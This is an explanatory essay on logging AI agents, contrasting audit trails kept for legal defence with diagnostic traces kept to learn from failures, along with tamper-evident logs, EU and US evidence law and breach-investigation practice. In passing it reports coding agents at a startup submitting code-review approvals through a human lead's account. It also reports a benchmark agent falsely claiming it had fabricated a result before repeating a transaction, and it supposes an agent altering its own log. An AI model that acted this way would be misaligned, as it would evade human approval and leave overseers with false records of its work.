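# Logging AI systems for legal defence and logging them to learn from failures

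## Why the same AI failure can be recorded in two ways

Organisations record what their AI systems do for two main reasons. The records can help them show a court, regulator or auditor that they followed the rules, and can help engineers find out why a system failed and stop the failure from happening again. Both uses often draw on the same data, but they lead to different choices about how much to record, how long to keep it and who may read it. Those choices matter more now that companies let AI systems spend money, change files and send messages with little supervision.

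### Agents and their records

Most of the difficulty concerns agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a code terminal. On its own, the model only produces output, usually text. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, assembles the model's instructions, runs the tools it requests and passes back the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that scaffolds also cause failures. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the scaffold didn't pass on all of the terminal's error messages. Anyone who investigates a failure therefore needs to know both what the model received and what it did.

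The basic record of an agent run is the transcript, which lists the instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. It may include a chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts. Engineers also call a transcript a trace or a trajectory, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares it to the execution trace programmers use to debug ordinary software. A transcript can still be wrong about what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says a flight is booked. That message is true only if the reservation database contains the booking.

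An audit trail is a record that an organisation keeps so that others can check who or what took each action, when, and on whose authority. One definition in *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". Tarleton State University's *AU-3* page restates NIST's security rule on the content of such records. They must establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. The list does not include the reason for the event.

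A diagnostic trace is a detailed record of a system's inputs, intermediate steps and outputs that engineers keep to explain failures. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a trace as a log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps from start to finish, and recommends scoring traces to find where the agent made mistakes. The transcript is the core of a diagnostic trace, but an investigator may also need the version of each tool, the state of a database at the time, or the screen that a human supervisor saw.

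### The double refund

A hypothetical company's refund agent pays a customer £4,800. In a later run, the agent handles the same customer's case again. At step 17 it calls a lookup tool to check for earlier refunds, and the tool returns an outdated ledger that lacks the first payment. At step 22 a supervisor approves the refund on a screen that shows the customer's name, the amount and a note that the ledger lists no earlier refund. At step 23 the agent pays the £4,800 again.

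| Step | Audit trail | Diagnostic trace |
|---|---|---|
| 17: ledger lookup | The agent's account read the customer's ledger, with the time | The query, the rows that the tool returned and the date of that copy of the ledger |
| 22: approval | The supervisor's account approved a refund of £4,800, with the time | The approval screen as the supervisor saw it, including the line about earlier refunds |
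| 23: payment | The agent's account sent £4,800 under that approval, with a payment reference | The model's output before the payment, any chain of thought, the exact tool call and the bank's reply |

The audit trail proves that a person approved the payment, which may be all the company needs if the only dispute is over authority. But on its own, it makes the supervisor look careless. The diagnostic trace shows that the agent and the supervisor both relied on the same outdated ledger, and that the supervisor's screen gave no sign of the first payment. A company with only the audit trail might retrain the supervisor and leave the lookup tool unchanged.

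There is some experimental evidence that what an approval screen shows affects what people approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. Volunteers who saw a conventional short prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests, while those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the earlier steps approved 32.5%. The study was exploratory, with 20 people in each group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A full log would not have been enough for the supervisor in the refund case unless it also showed how old the ledger was.

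Agents have repeated transactions in tests. In one of the simulated business tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, from the software company Salesforce (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), an agent completed a $15.50 checkout correctly and awarded the customer 155 loyalty points. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had never supplied. The agent wrongly said it had fabricated the earlier result, and on a later turn it ran the whole checkout again. Automatic checks on the agent's actions, their order and its replies all passed, because every required step had taken place. Only a check of the final account exposed the error, because the balance was 310 points instead of 155. An auditor with a checklist of required actions would also have passed this run. An engineer looking for the cause would start with the conversation between the two checkouts, which a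 list of transactions leaves out.

### How the two records differ

An auditor, a regulator or a judge reads an audit trail to learn whether someone with authority allowed the payment. An engineer reads a diagnostic trace to learn why the payment went through when nobody who knew about the first one would have allowed it. According to Shi and DiFranzo (2026) in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, developers need detailed steps, errors and the state of the surrounding systems, while auditors need permissions, policy versions and the decisions people made. They say someone affected by the agent's action may need only an account of that action, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected.

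The engineer does a root-cause analysis, which looks for the conditions that produced a failure so that they can be changed. Ezell and colleagues borrow the method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an individual error back to the design and management of the system. For the refund, the engineer would look beyond the second payment to find out why the tool served an old ledger and why the approval screen did not show the ledger's date.

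That inquiry needs a lot of detail, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. For example, the date on a copy of a ledger may seem trivial until the company pays the same bill twice. An audit trail of the same run could fit on a few lines, but the longer record does not necessarily contain everything in the shorter one. Shi and DiFranzo note that a tool history can show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient.

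*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a real case of this kind at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code. Of 263 changes in October 2026, 71 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, recorded these as ordinary approvals by the technical lead, while the session transcripts showed that agents had submitted them. Neither the GitHub record nor the thousands of detailed session files could show an auditor whether Manji or an agent had made the decision to approve, because nobody had written that down.

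A good audit trail is one that a sceptical outsider can rely on. It should be complete, link each action to an identifiable person or account, and be hard to alter without detection. It helps if someone other than the party under scrutiny keeps it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through an example in which an agent's own log lists three emails and an independent gateway shows four. An approval record also needs enough context to show what was approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify the item, the sequence of steps or the version of the policy that her approval covered. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats even a well-protected approval record as limited evidence, because it can show only that the record existed in a fixed form. Such a record would not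 show whether the supervisor in the refund case understood the payment.

A good diagnostic trace lets an engineer explain the failure and, ideally, reproduce it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have the exact model version, exact run settings and complete inputs. Recording failed attempts and wrong turns makes the trace more useful to the engineer, but a lawyer preparing the company's defence may prefer to have them left out.

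Gaps in the two records tend to hurt different people. If the audit trail lacks the approval at step 22, the company cannot show that it controlled its own payments, and a supervisor who followed the procedure cannot prove it. If the diagnostic trace is missing, the company may still be well placed to defend itself legally, while the supervisor takes the blame for a fault in a database. The fault also remains, and some later customers may lose money because of it, although this one gained. People outside the company have the least information. In 63 public papers and documents on agents, Shi and DiFranzo found clear evidence of monitoring or traces in 37, but clear evidence of a way for people to challenge an agent's action in only one. Their count covers only published material, so some companies may have complaint procedures that they do not describe.

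### One file for both purposes

One file can serve both purposes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes building traces from audit records by arranging them to show how one decision led to another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including plans an agent rejected, and advises organisations that deploy agents to add protection against tampering. A company that followed this advice could hold in one place most of what the refund table describes. The two purposes conflict over what the company logs, what its staff write about the logs, how long it keeps them and with whom it shares them.

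Companies cannot freely choose what to capture, because laws such as the EU AI Act require logging for high-risk systems, as *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes. Deciding what to record beyond any legal minimum can be awkward. Suppose that before step 23 the model had written that the ledger looked old, and the agent had then paid anyway. An engineer would want that sentence more than anything else in the file, and so would the lawyer of anyone who sued the company.

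The lawyer could ask for it in discovery (called disclosure in English courts), the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Discovery can cover emails, chat messages and draft reports as well as logs, so a judge may read an engineer's hasty remark about the ledger.

Legal privilege lets a party withhold certain communications, such as those made to obtain legal advice. It protects the communication, but others can still ask about the underlying facts. The company could probably withhold a letter asking its lawyer about the double payment, but attaching the transcript to that letter would not make the transcript privileged.

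These rules most affect what people write after a failure. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) distinguish records from a system, such as operating logs, from records about it, such as risk assessments and notes. Once the company has switched logging on, the refund transcript will contain the outdated ledger whether or not employees want it recorded. But an employee has to be willing to write a frank memo on why the lookup tool lags behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit can make employees less willing.

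The logs needed to explain a failure may also be deleted before anyone notices it. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years to support audits and legal discovery. Cost is one reason for the short periods. If the refund company followed this schedule and its accountants noticed the second £4,800 after four months, only the compliance log would remain. That log would show the approval, but nobody could explain it unless the ledger rows had been included too.

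Keeping a full trace and showing it to everyone would be no better, because it may hold customers' messages, account details and login credentials. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience a limited view of a common record, with the same action identifier on every view. For the refund, the auditor would see the approval and the authority behind it, and the engineer would see the ledger rows and the model's output. The customer would get a notice explaining the second payment and a way to dispute any demand to return it. If their accounts of step 23 disagreed, all three could use the identifier to find the same entry.

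## How an audit trail proves what was done

For an audit trail to settle a dispute, software must first capture the event, link it to an account and an authority, seal the entry so that later changes can be detected, and store it. Once the dispute begins, someone has to find the entry, hand it over and satisfy a judge that it is genuine. Engineers make most of the decisions that matter long before then.

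### From event to entry

Logging software records only what someone has set it up to record. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a set of teaching exercises on AI evidence, lists some of the choices. Engineers may log a tool call with its arguments and results, or only the fact that it happened. They may keep every request or one in a hundred, and may record which model version answered or only that the service answered. Recording less can be a sensible way to save money. But a company that keeps a random one in a hundred requests has a 99% chance of having no record of the one in dispute.

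Some of these choices determine who takes the blame. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of a log that records an approver's name but not how long after the request appeared they approved it. The log can prove that someone approved the request, but not whether they looked at it for two minutes or half a second. The supervisor in the refund case may have read every line of a misleading screen, but she could not prove it with a log like this.

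An entry also needs a reliable link between the account and whoever used it. Bashi AI lost that link when its agents submitted approvals through Manji's account. The usual remedy is to give each agent its own login and to log the permission behind each action, such as a policy that lets the refund agent pay up to £5,000 with one supervisor's approval. The approval system can also add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed that exact text, but it doesn't prove that the supervisor did, because someone else could have used her unlocked laptop.

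Inaccurate clocks can also make a log show events in the wrong order. Suppose the supervisor approves the refund at 14:02:10 and the agent pays it at 14:02:31, but the payment server's clock runs 40 seconds slow. The log will show the payment at 14:01:51, before the approval, and a company that followed its own procedure will appear to have broken it. Engineers therefore synchronise clocks and give entries sequence numbers.

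### Chaining the entries

Once an entry exists, the company needs a way to show that nobody has changed it. The standard tool is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find another input that produces a given SHA-256 hash.

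A hash chain links each entry to all the entries before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_(i-1) is the hash of the previous link. The chain starts from a fixed public value, h_0. For the refund, the three entries are:

- e_1: the agent's account read the customer's ledger (step 17)
- e_2: the supervisor's account approved a refund of £4,800 (step 22)
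- e_3: the agent's account paid £4,800 under that approval (step 23)

The software computes h_1 from h_0 and e_1, then h_2 from h_1 and e_2, then h_3 from h_2 and e_3. Suppose the supervisor fears for her job and edits the log to change £4,800 to £480 in e_2, so that the agent appears to have paid ten times what she approved. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the results below. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

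| Entry | Hash stored at the time | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| e_1, ledger lookup | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e_2, approval | b052 | e6f3 |
| e_3, payment | 49da | 18b7 |

The mismatch begins at e_2, so the auditor knows where to look. If the supervisor also replaces b052 with e6f3, the stored hash for e_3 no longer matches. If she replaces that hash too, the log is consistent again and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

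To fix this, the company has to put a copy of the latest hash where she cannot reach it. It could send 49da to its bank, its auditor or a commercial timestamping service. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where it would have been very hard to alter afterwards. An outside copy also exposes missing entries at the end of a log. Without e_3 the log is still a valid chain of two entries, but anyone who holds 49da can tell that it was once longer. Entries added since the last outside copy can still be rewritten without detection, so a company that sends one hash a day leaves up to a day's entries unprotected.

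Hash chains detect changes to a log but don't prevent them. For prevention, AWS recommends keeping audit trails in write-once storage, with a setting that blocks changes and deletion for a fixed period. It also advises companies to strip personal data from logs before storing them. This limits what the logs can prove, because the hashes then cover only the stripped version and nobody can use them to check what the software removed.

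### Proving one entry among a million

A hash chain is awkward for proving a single entry. To prove that the approval belongs to a chain, the company would have to show the checker every entry between the approval and the latest outside hash. If a million entries followed it, the checker would have to compute about a million hashes and would see a lot of information about other customers.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until a single hash remains. That last hash is the root, and the company gives it to an outsider as before. Add a fourth entry to the refund log, a notice to the customer, and write a_i for H(e_i). Then:

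root = H( H(a_1 ‖ a_2) ‖ H(a_3 ‖ a_4) )

To prove that e_2 is in the log, the company gives the checker e_2 and two hashes, a_1 and H(a_3 ‖ a_4), but not the other three entries. The checker hashes e_2 to get a_2, joins it to a_1 and hashes the pair, then joins the result to the other hash and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, e_2 was in the log when the company sent the root out.

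The proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes because the software halves the number of hashes twice to reach the root. A log of a million entries needs about 20 halvings, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, so its proof contains about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up only about 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million entries adds one more hash.

If an entry can only be "approved" or "refused", an outsider could work out which by hashing both words and comparing the results with the entry's hash. Designers therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. A company can also delete the text of an old entry, and if it keeps the hash, the rest of the tree can still be verified.

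Web browsers already rely on this method through Certificate Transparency, a scheme in which public logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A Merkle tree lets anyone check that a certificate is in a log. A related proof shows that today's tree contains every entry from yesterday's tree in the same order, so a log's operator cannot remove an entry without being detected.

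### What a seal cannot prove

Sealing a log entry shows that it has not changed since it was sealed, but not that it is true or that the log is complete. The note about earlier refunds on the supervisor's screen matched the ledger but not what had actually happened. A hash chain would preserve that note, just as it would preserve an entry that someone had invented or that an agent with access to its own log had altered before sealing. If nobody logged the second payment, the missing entry would leave no gap in the chain.

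The British Post Office scandal shows how much damage a trusted but false record can do. Between 1999 and 2015, UK courts convicted more than 900 people who ran Post Office branches, largely on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. English criminal courts at the time presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could change branch accounts remotely. A hash chain would have made some later tampering easier to detect, but it would also have preserved the false shortfalls.

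The best way to check whether a log is true is to compare it with a record kept by someone with different interests. The refund company's bank has its own list of payments, which would show £4,800 leaving twice whatever the company's log contained. For events that leave no outside record, the company can make a known payment in a test account, or have an agent attempt a forbidden action, and see whether the right entry appears. Sequence numbers help to find entries lost between capture and storage, but they cannot reveal an event that the software never captured.

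### What European law requires companies to log

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which are mainly AI used in sensitive fields that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and supervise its operation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also sets minimum log contents, including the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified a match. Providers of other high-risk systems have more freedom to choose what to log, and Article 12 does not require a hash chain.

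Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The refund agent probably falls outside both groups, since paying refunds is not on the Act's list. The company would still have to keep ordinary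 accounting records of the refunds.

Article 12 leaves the technical detail to standards, which are still being developed. The main international one is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and a model for organising the information. ComplexDiscovery reports that voting on the final draft opened on 28 August 2026. Votes at this stage normally last eight weeks and allow only editorial changes, so companies can already design their logs around the draft with little risk.

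The European standards are further behind. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, which also supports Article 12 and had only reached public enquiry in spring 2026. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the international standard. That would leave less than six months before the first logging duties apply.

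### How a missing log can count against a company

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), takes effect much sooner and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products. The new directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

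Under Article 9, a person seeking compensation can ask the court to make the defendant disclose evidence. The claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court may also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form. For an agent, that could mean turning several thousand lines of tool calls into something a judge can follow.

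Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but eases it. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must do the same if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. If a product is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

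An agent sold in 2027 to sort a family's photographs might delete ten years of pictures. The Directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for work. If the developer refuses to hand over its log of the deletion, the court presumes a defect, and the developer has to prove that there was none. The outcome is less certain if the developer never kept a log, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. The family would probably argue that deleting the pictures was an obvious malfunction, or that the missing log made proof excessively difficult.

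For high-risk systems, failing to log may lead to a presumption of defect once the AI Act's duties apply. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give a product without legally required logging as an example of a breach of safety rules. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and most claims expire only after ten years. A developer that deleted its logs after six months could therefore meet the AI Act's minimum retention period but have no logs to use in its defence against a later claim.

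The double refund would not qualify for compensation under the Directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of private data. The refund company is not an individual and what it lost was money, so it would have to rely on its contract with the lookup tool's supplier.

National parliaments must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many were running late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other member states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption, so more states have probably finished since.

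If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, but national courts must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Reed Smith also found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use softer wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. Since the Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary that test, courts may have to decide whether the softer versions are lawful.

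### Getting a log admitted in a US court

US federal courts have no special rule for agent logs, so parties use the rules for other machine records. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) quotes the basic test in Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party claims. For machine records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party meet this low bar by describing the process that produced the record and showing that the process gives accurate results. For example, an engineer from the refund company could explain how the payment system writes its entries.

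Since 2017, a company has often been able to authenticate its records with a written certificate instead of an engineer's testimony. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) accepts certification from a qualified person for records generated by an electronic process. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of electronic data. If the copy's hash matches the original's, the certificate can say so, and the court can treat the copy as genuine. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record.

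Even a genuine record may be unreliable. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), from the judges and lawyers who draft changes to these rules, cites the official note to Rule 902(13), under which an opponent can still object that certified computer output is unreliable. For the refund, a certificate could establish that the ledger copy came from the lookup tool, but the other side could still prove that the copy was out of date.

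The hearsay rule generally bars a party from using a statement that a person made outside court to prove that the statement is true. Courts usually treat a time that a server writes automatically as outside the rule, because no person wrote it. If the supervisor typed "I checked the ledger", the rule would apply, and the company would probably use the exception for records that a business makes routinely. Rule 803(6)(E) lets the opponent keep such a record out by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

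Text that a model wrote does not clearly belong to either group. If the refund agent wrote the note about earlier refunds, no person made the statement, but the note is much less reliable than a clock. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes a forthcoming article on this gap by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Bellin points out that no rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The article proposes treating AI statements as hearsay, so that courts can use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit.

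Furman's committee chose instead to draft a new Rule 707. It reasoned that cross-examination is the remedy for hearsay and that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. The draft would apply the reliability tests for expert witnesses to AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and others disagreed over whether an expert should always have to explain the system.

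In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward. It kept a narrower draft that refers to artificial intelligence. That draft would require notice to the other side and would normally require an expert unless there is other strong proof, such as validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. If the committee ever adopts that draft, good logs would help a party get AI evidence admitted.

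That does not look likely soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

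Draft Rule 707 would not affect most of an audit trail, because an entry showing that the agent's account paid £4,800 at a certain time is not an expert opinion. The rule would matter if the company asked another model to read the transcript and explain why the agent paid twice, then offered that explanation to the court without an expert. As of late August 2026, ComplexDiscovery had not yet identified a court order that directly tested whether an agent log is authentic.

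### Two recorders in one car

UN Regulation 157 already requires carmakers to record when control passes between a person and a machine. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which can steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without input from the driver. Cars with these systems must have a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, that logs when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it, and when it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason code such as a system failure or an unfastened seat belt. The data must be protected against tampering and should survive a serious crash.

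The event data recorder instead captures the physical course of a crash, including the car's speed, use of the accelerator and brakes, the change in speed on impact and airbag deployment. Under UN Regulation 160, it covers about five seconds before the impact and a fraction of a second after. EU law has required one in every new car since July 2024.

After a car hits a stationary lorry, the car's driver may blame the automated system. The control recorder may show that the system was driving, that it alerted the driver to take over and that the driver grabbed the wheel four seconds later. This record is very close to an audit trail, and liability may depend on it. The control recorder cannot show the car's speed or how hard anyone braked. The event data recorder can show that the car was travelling at 90 km/h and that braking began one second before impact, but not, on its own, whether the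 driver or the system applied the brakes.

Investigators can line up the two records because the control recorder also logs the signal that triggers the event data recorder. They can then work out the order of the handover and the braking, although one-second timestamps may be too coarse if the two came close together. Neither record shows why the system failed to react to the lorry earlier. To find that out, investigators need the camera and radar data and the software's internal records, which neither regulation requires these recorders to keep.

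## How lawsuits discourage candid records and force logs to be kept

The camera data and software records that could explain why the car missed the lorry would also help anyone who sued the carmaker. Under US law, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant records it has, including logs it would normally delete. But it usually has no duty to write an analysis of what went wrong, and an honest analysis may become the other side's strongest evidence. Lawsuits can therefore lead a company to keep more raw data but write less about why a failure happened.

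### How a US lawsuit reaches internal records

Suppose the refund company operates in the United States and dismisses the supervisor over the second £4,800. She sues for discrimination and argues that the company made her a scapegoat for a fault in its own software.

The company's duty to preserve evidence may begin before she files anything. According to Reed Smith's *Privilege and the post-incident investigation*, a guide for companies after serious accidents, a party must suspend routine deletion once it reasonably anticipates litigation. Its lawyers normally do this by issuing a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to keep everything relevant. If the company deletes debugging logs after 14 days and her lawyer writes on day 10, the company must stop the deletion. If nobody has reason to expect a dispute until day 60, the company will already have deleted the ledger rows without breaching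 its duty.

After the suit begins, her lawyers send written requests for documents. Federal rules entitle them to material relevant to the dispute, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. They could ask for the transcript, the approval screen and every message in which engineers discussed the lookup tool. The company can object that a request is too broad, and a judge decides if the two sides cannot agree. The lawyers can also question employees under oath before trial, in sessions called depositions.

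If the company claims privilege over any of this, it must list what it is withholding and why. Many investigations have both a legal and a business purpose, and US courts disagree about when privilege covers them. Reed Smith explains that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC protects an internal investigation if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, while the appeals court covering California asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on the question but dismissed it in 2023 without deciding.

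Work-product protection is a separate US rule that shields material prepared because litigation is expected. Under a widely used test, a document qualifies only if nobody would have prepared it in substantially similar form without the prospect of a lawsuit. Engineers would normally investigate a double payment anyway to prevent another, so their ordinary review would probably fail that test. Even if a document qualifies, the other side can obtain its factual parts by showing a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Judges almost never order a party to hand over its lawyers' opinions. As with privilege, the protection does not cover the underlying facts, so the supervisor's lawyers could still ask an engineer in a deposition how old the ledger was.

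Lawyers call it spoliation when a party loses or destroys evidence that it had a duty to preserve. For electronic records, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the data and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harmed the supervisor's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the missing ledger. The harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the missing data was unfavourable or deciding the case against the company, require a finding that the company intended to deprive her of the evidence. Rule 37(b) also allows sanctions for disobeying a discovery order, and these do not require that intent.

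A judge applied these rules to Google in an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic. Google's chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned history on, and the company left that choice to them. In 2023 the judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to preserve evidence. He told the jury it could infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic.

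### Why logs survive and explanations may not

The software records the refund transcript whether or not the company's staff want it, but someone has to be willing to write a frank memo about the lookup tool. The company could choose not to log the lookup, but it needs logs every day to run and repair its systems. Once the logs exist, a litigation hold can stop the company from deleting them. A chain of thought may read like an analysis, but it counts as a log here because the software records it automatically.

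Discovery generally does not require a company to write new documents. If the refund company never commissions the memo, the supervisor cannot obtain spoliation sanctions for its absence, because the company has destroyed nothing. Her lawyers would have to work out the cause from the raw logs, perhaps with an expert she has to pay.

### The interviews with breach lawyers

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) gives detailed evidence of how lawyers act on these incentives after hackers break into a company. Many victims first call a lawyer, who then hires and directs forensic investigators to work out how the hackers got in. The lawyer's involvement is supposed to help keep the findings out of later lawsuits.

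The researchers held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They began with 24 public lists of firms that cyber insurers had approved, and contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of them. They also approached lawyers, insurers and investigators known for this work, emailed the heads of cybersecurity practices at large law firms, and followed up interviewees' recommendations. They spoke to lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and to investigators at 65% of the cybersecurity firms with similar ties. They left out companies' own general counsel because few of them specialise in breaches.

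Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and took place by video. At least two of the three researchers attended, and one took notes. The researchers did not record the interviews because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or deter them from taking part. Afterwards they sent all participants a summary to check, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

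#### The Capital One ruling

Many of the lawyers traced their current caution to a court ruling about the bank Capital One. In 2019 the bank discovered that someone had stolen the personal data of about 100 million customers. A day later it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. Mandiant's report gave a timeline, explained which defences had failed and recommended repairs. Debevoise received it first, then shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical staff.

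Customers sued Capital One and asked for the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different if no lawsuit had been expected. The court noted that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach and that technical and management staff had received the report. Sharing it with the people who had to repair the systems weakened the bank's claim that it was a legal document.

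Lawyers reacted by trying harder to make investigations look like legal work. They gave the findings to fewer people and hired investigators who had never worked for the client. One lawyer began to recommend paying investigators from the client's legal budget instead of its IT budget. Many also began having less put in writing, a method that did not depend on privilege.

#### What the lawyers wanted left out

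All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report. About half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of investigations had produced a written report before Capital One, and that at least 75% now did not. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document all the client's mistakes.

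When lawyers did want a report, they helped to draft it. One told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Some lawyers accepted only a short set of slides or a timeline, and others wrote their own summary for the client, which they thought a court was more likely to treat as privileged.

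Several lawyers particularly wanted to avoid written recommendations. One gave the example of an investigator who suggests nine security improvements. If the client adopts three and one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the next plaintiff can use the list as evidence of negligence. Lawyers also worried that general security advice would make the work look like an ordinary business service. Some said the advice was often boilerplate or marketing for the investigator's other services.

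The investigators described practical problems with giving advice only in speech. One pointed out that nobody can read out 7,000 internet addresses that a client needs to block. Staff who hear a spoken briefing may leave, and the IT department has no document to show when it asks managers for money. Recommendations can also change when a lawyer passes them on, which the researchers' sources compared to the children's game of telephone. Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough, although several disagreed.

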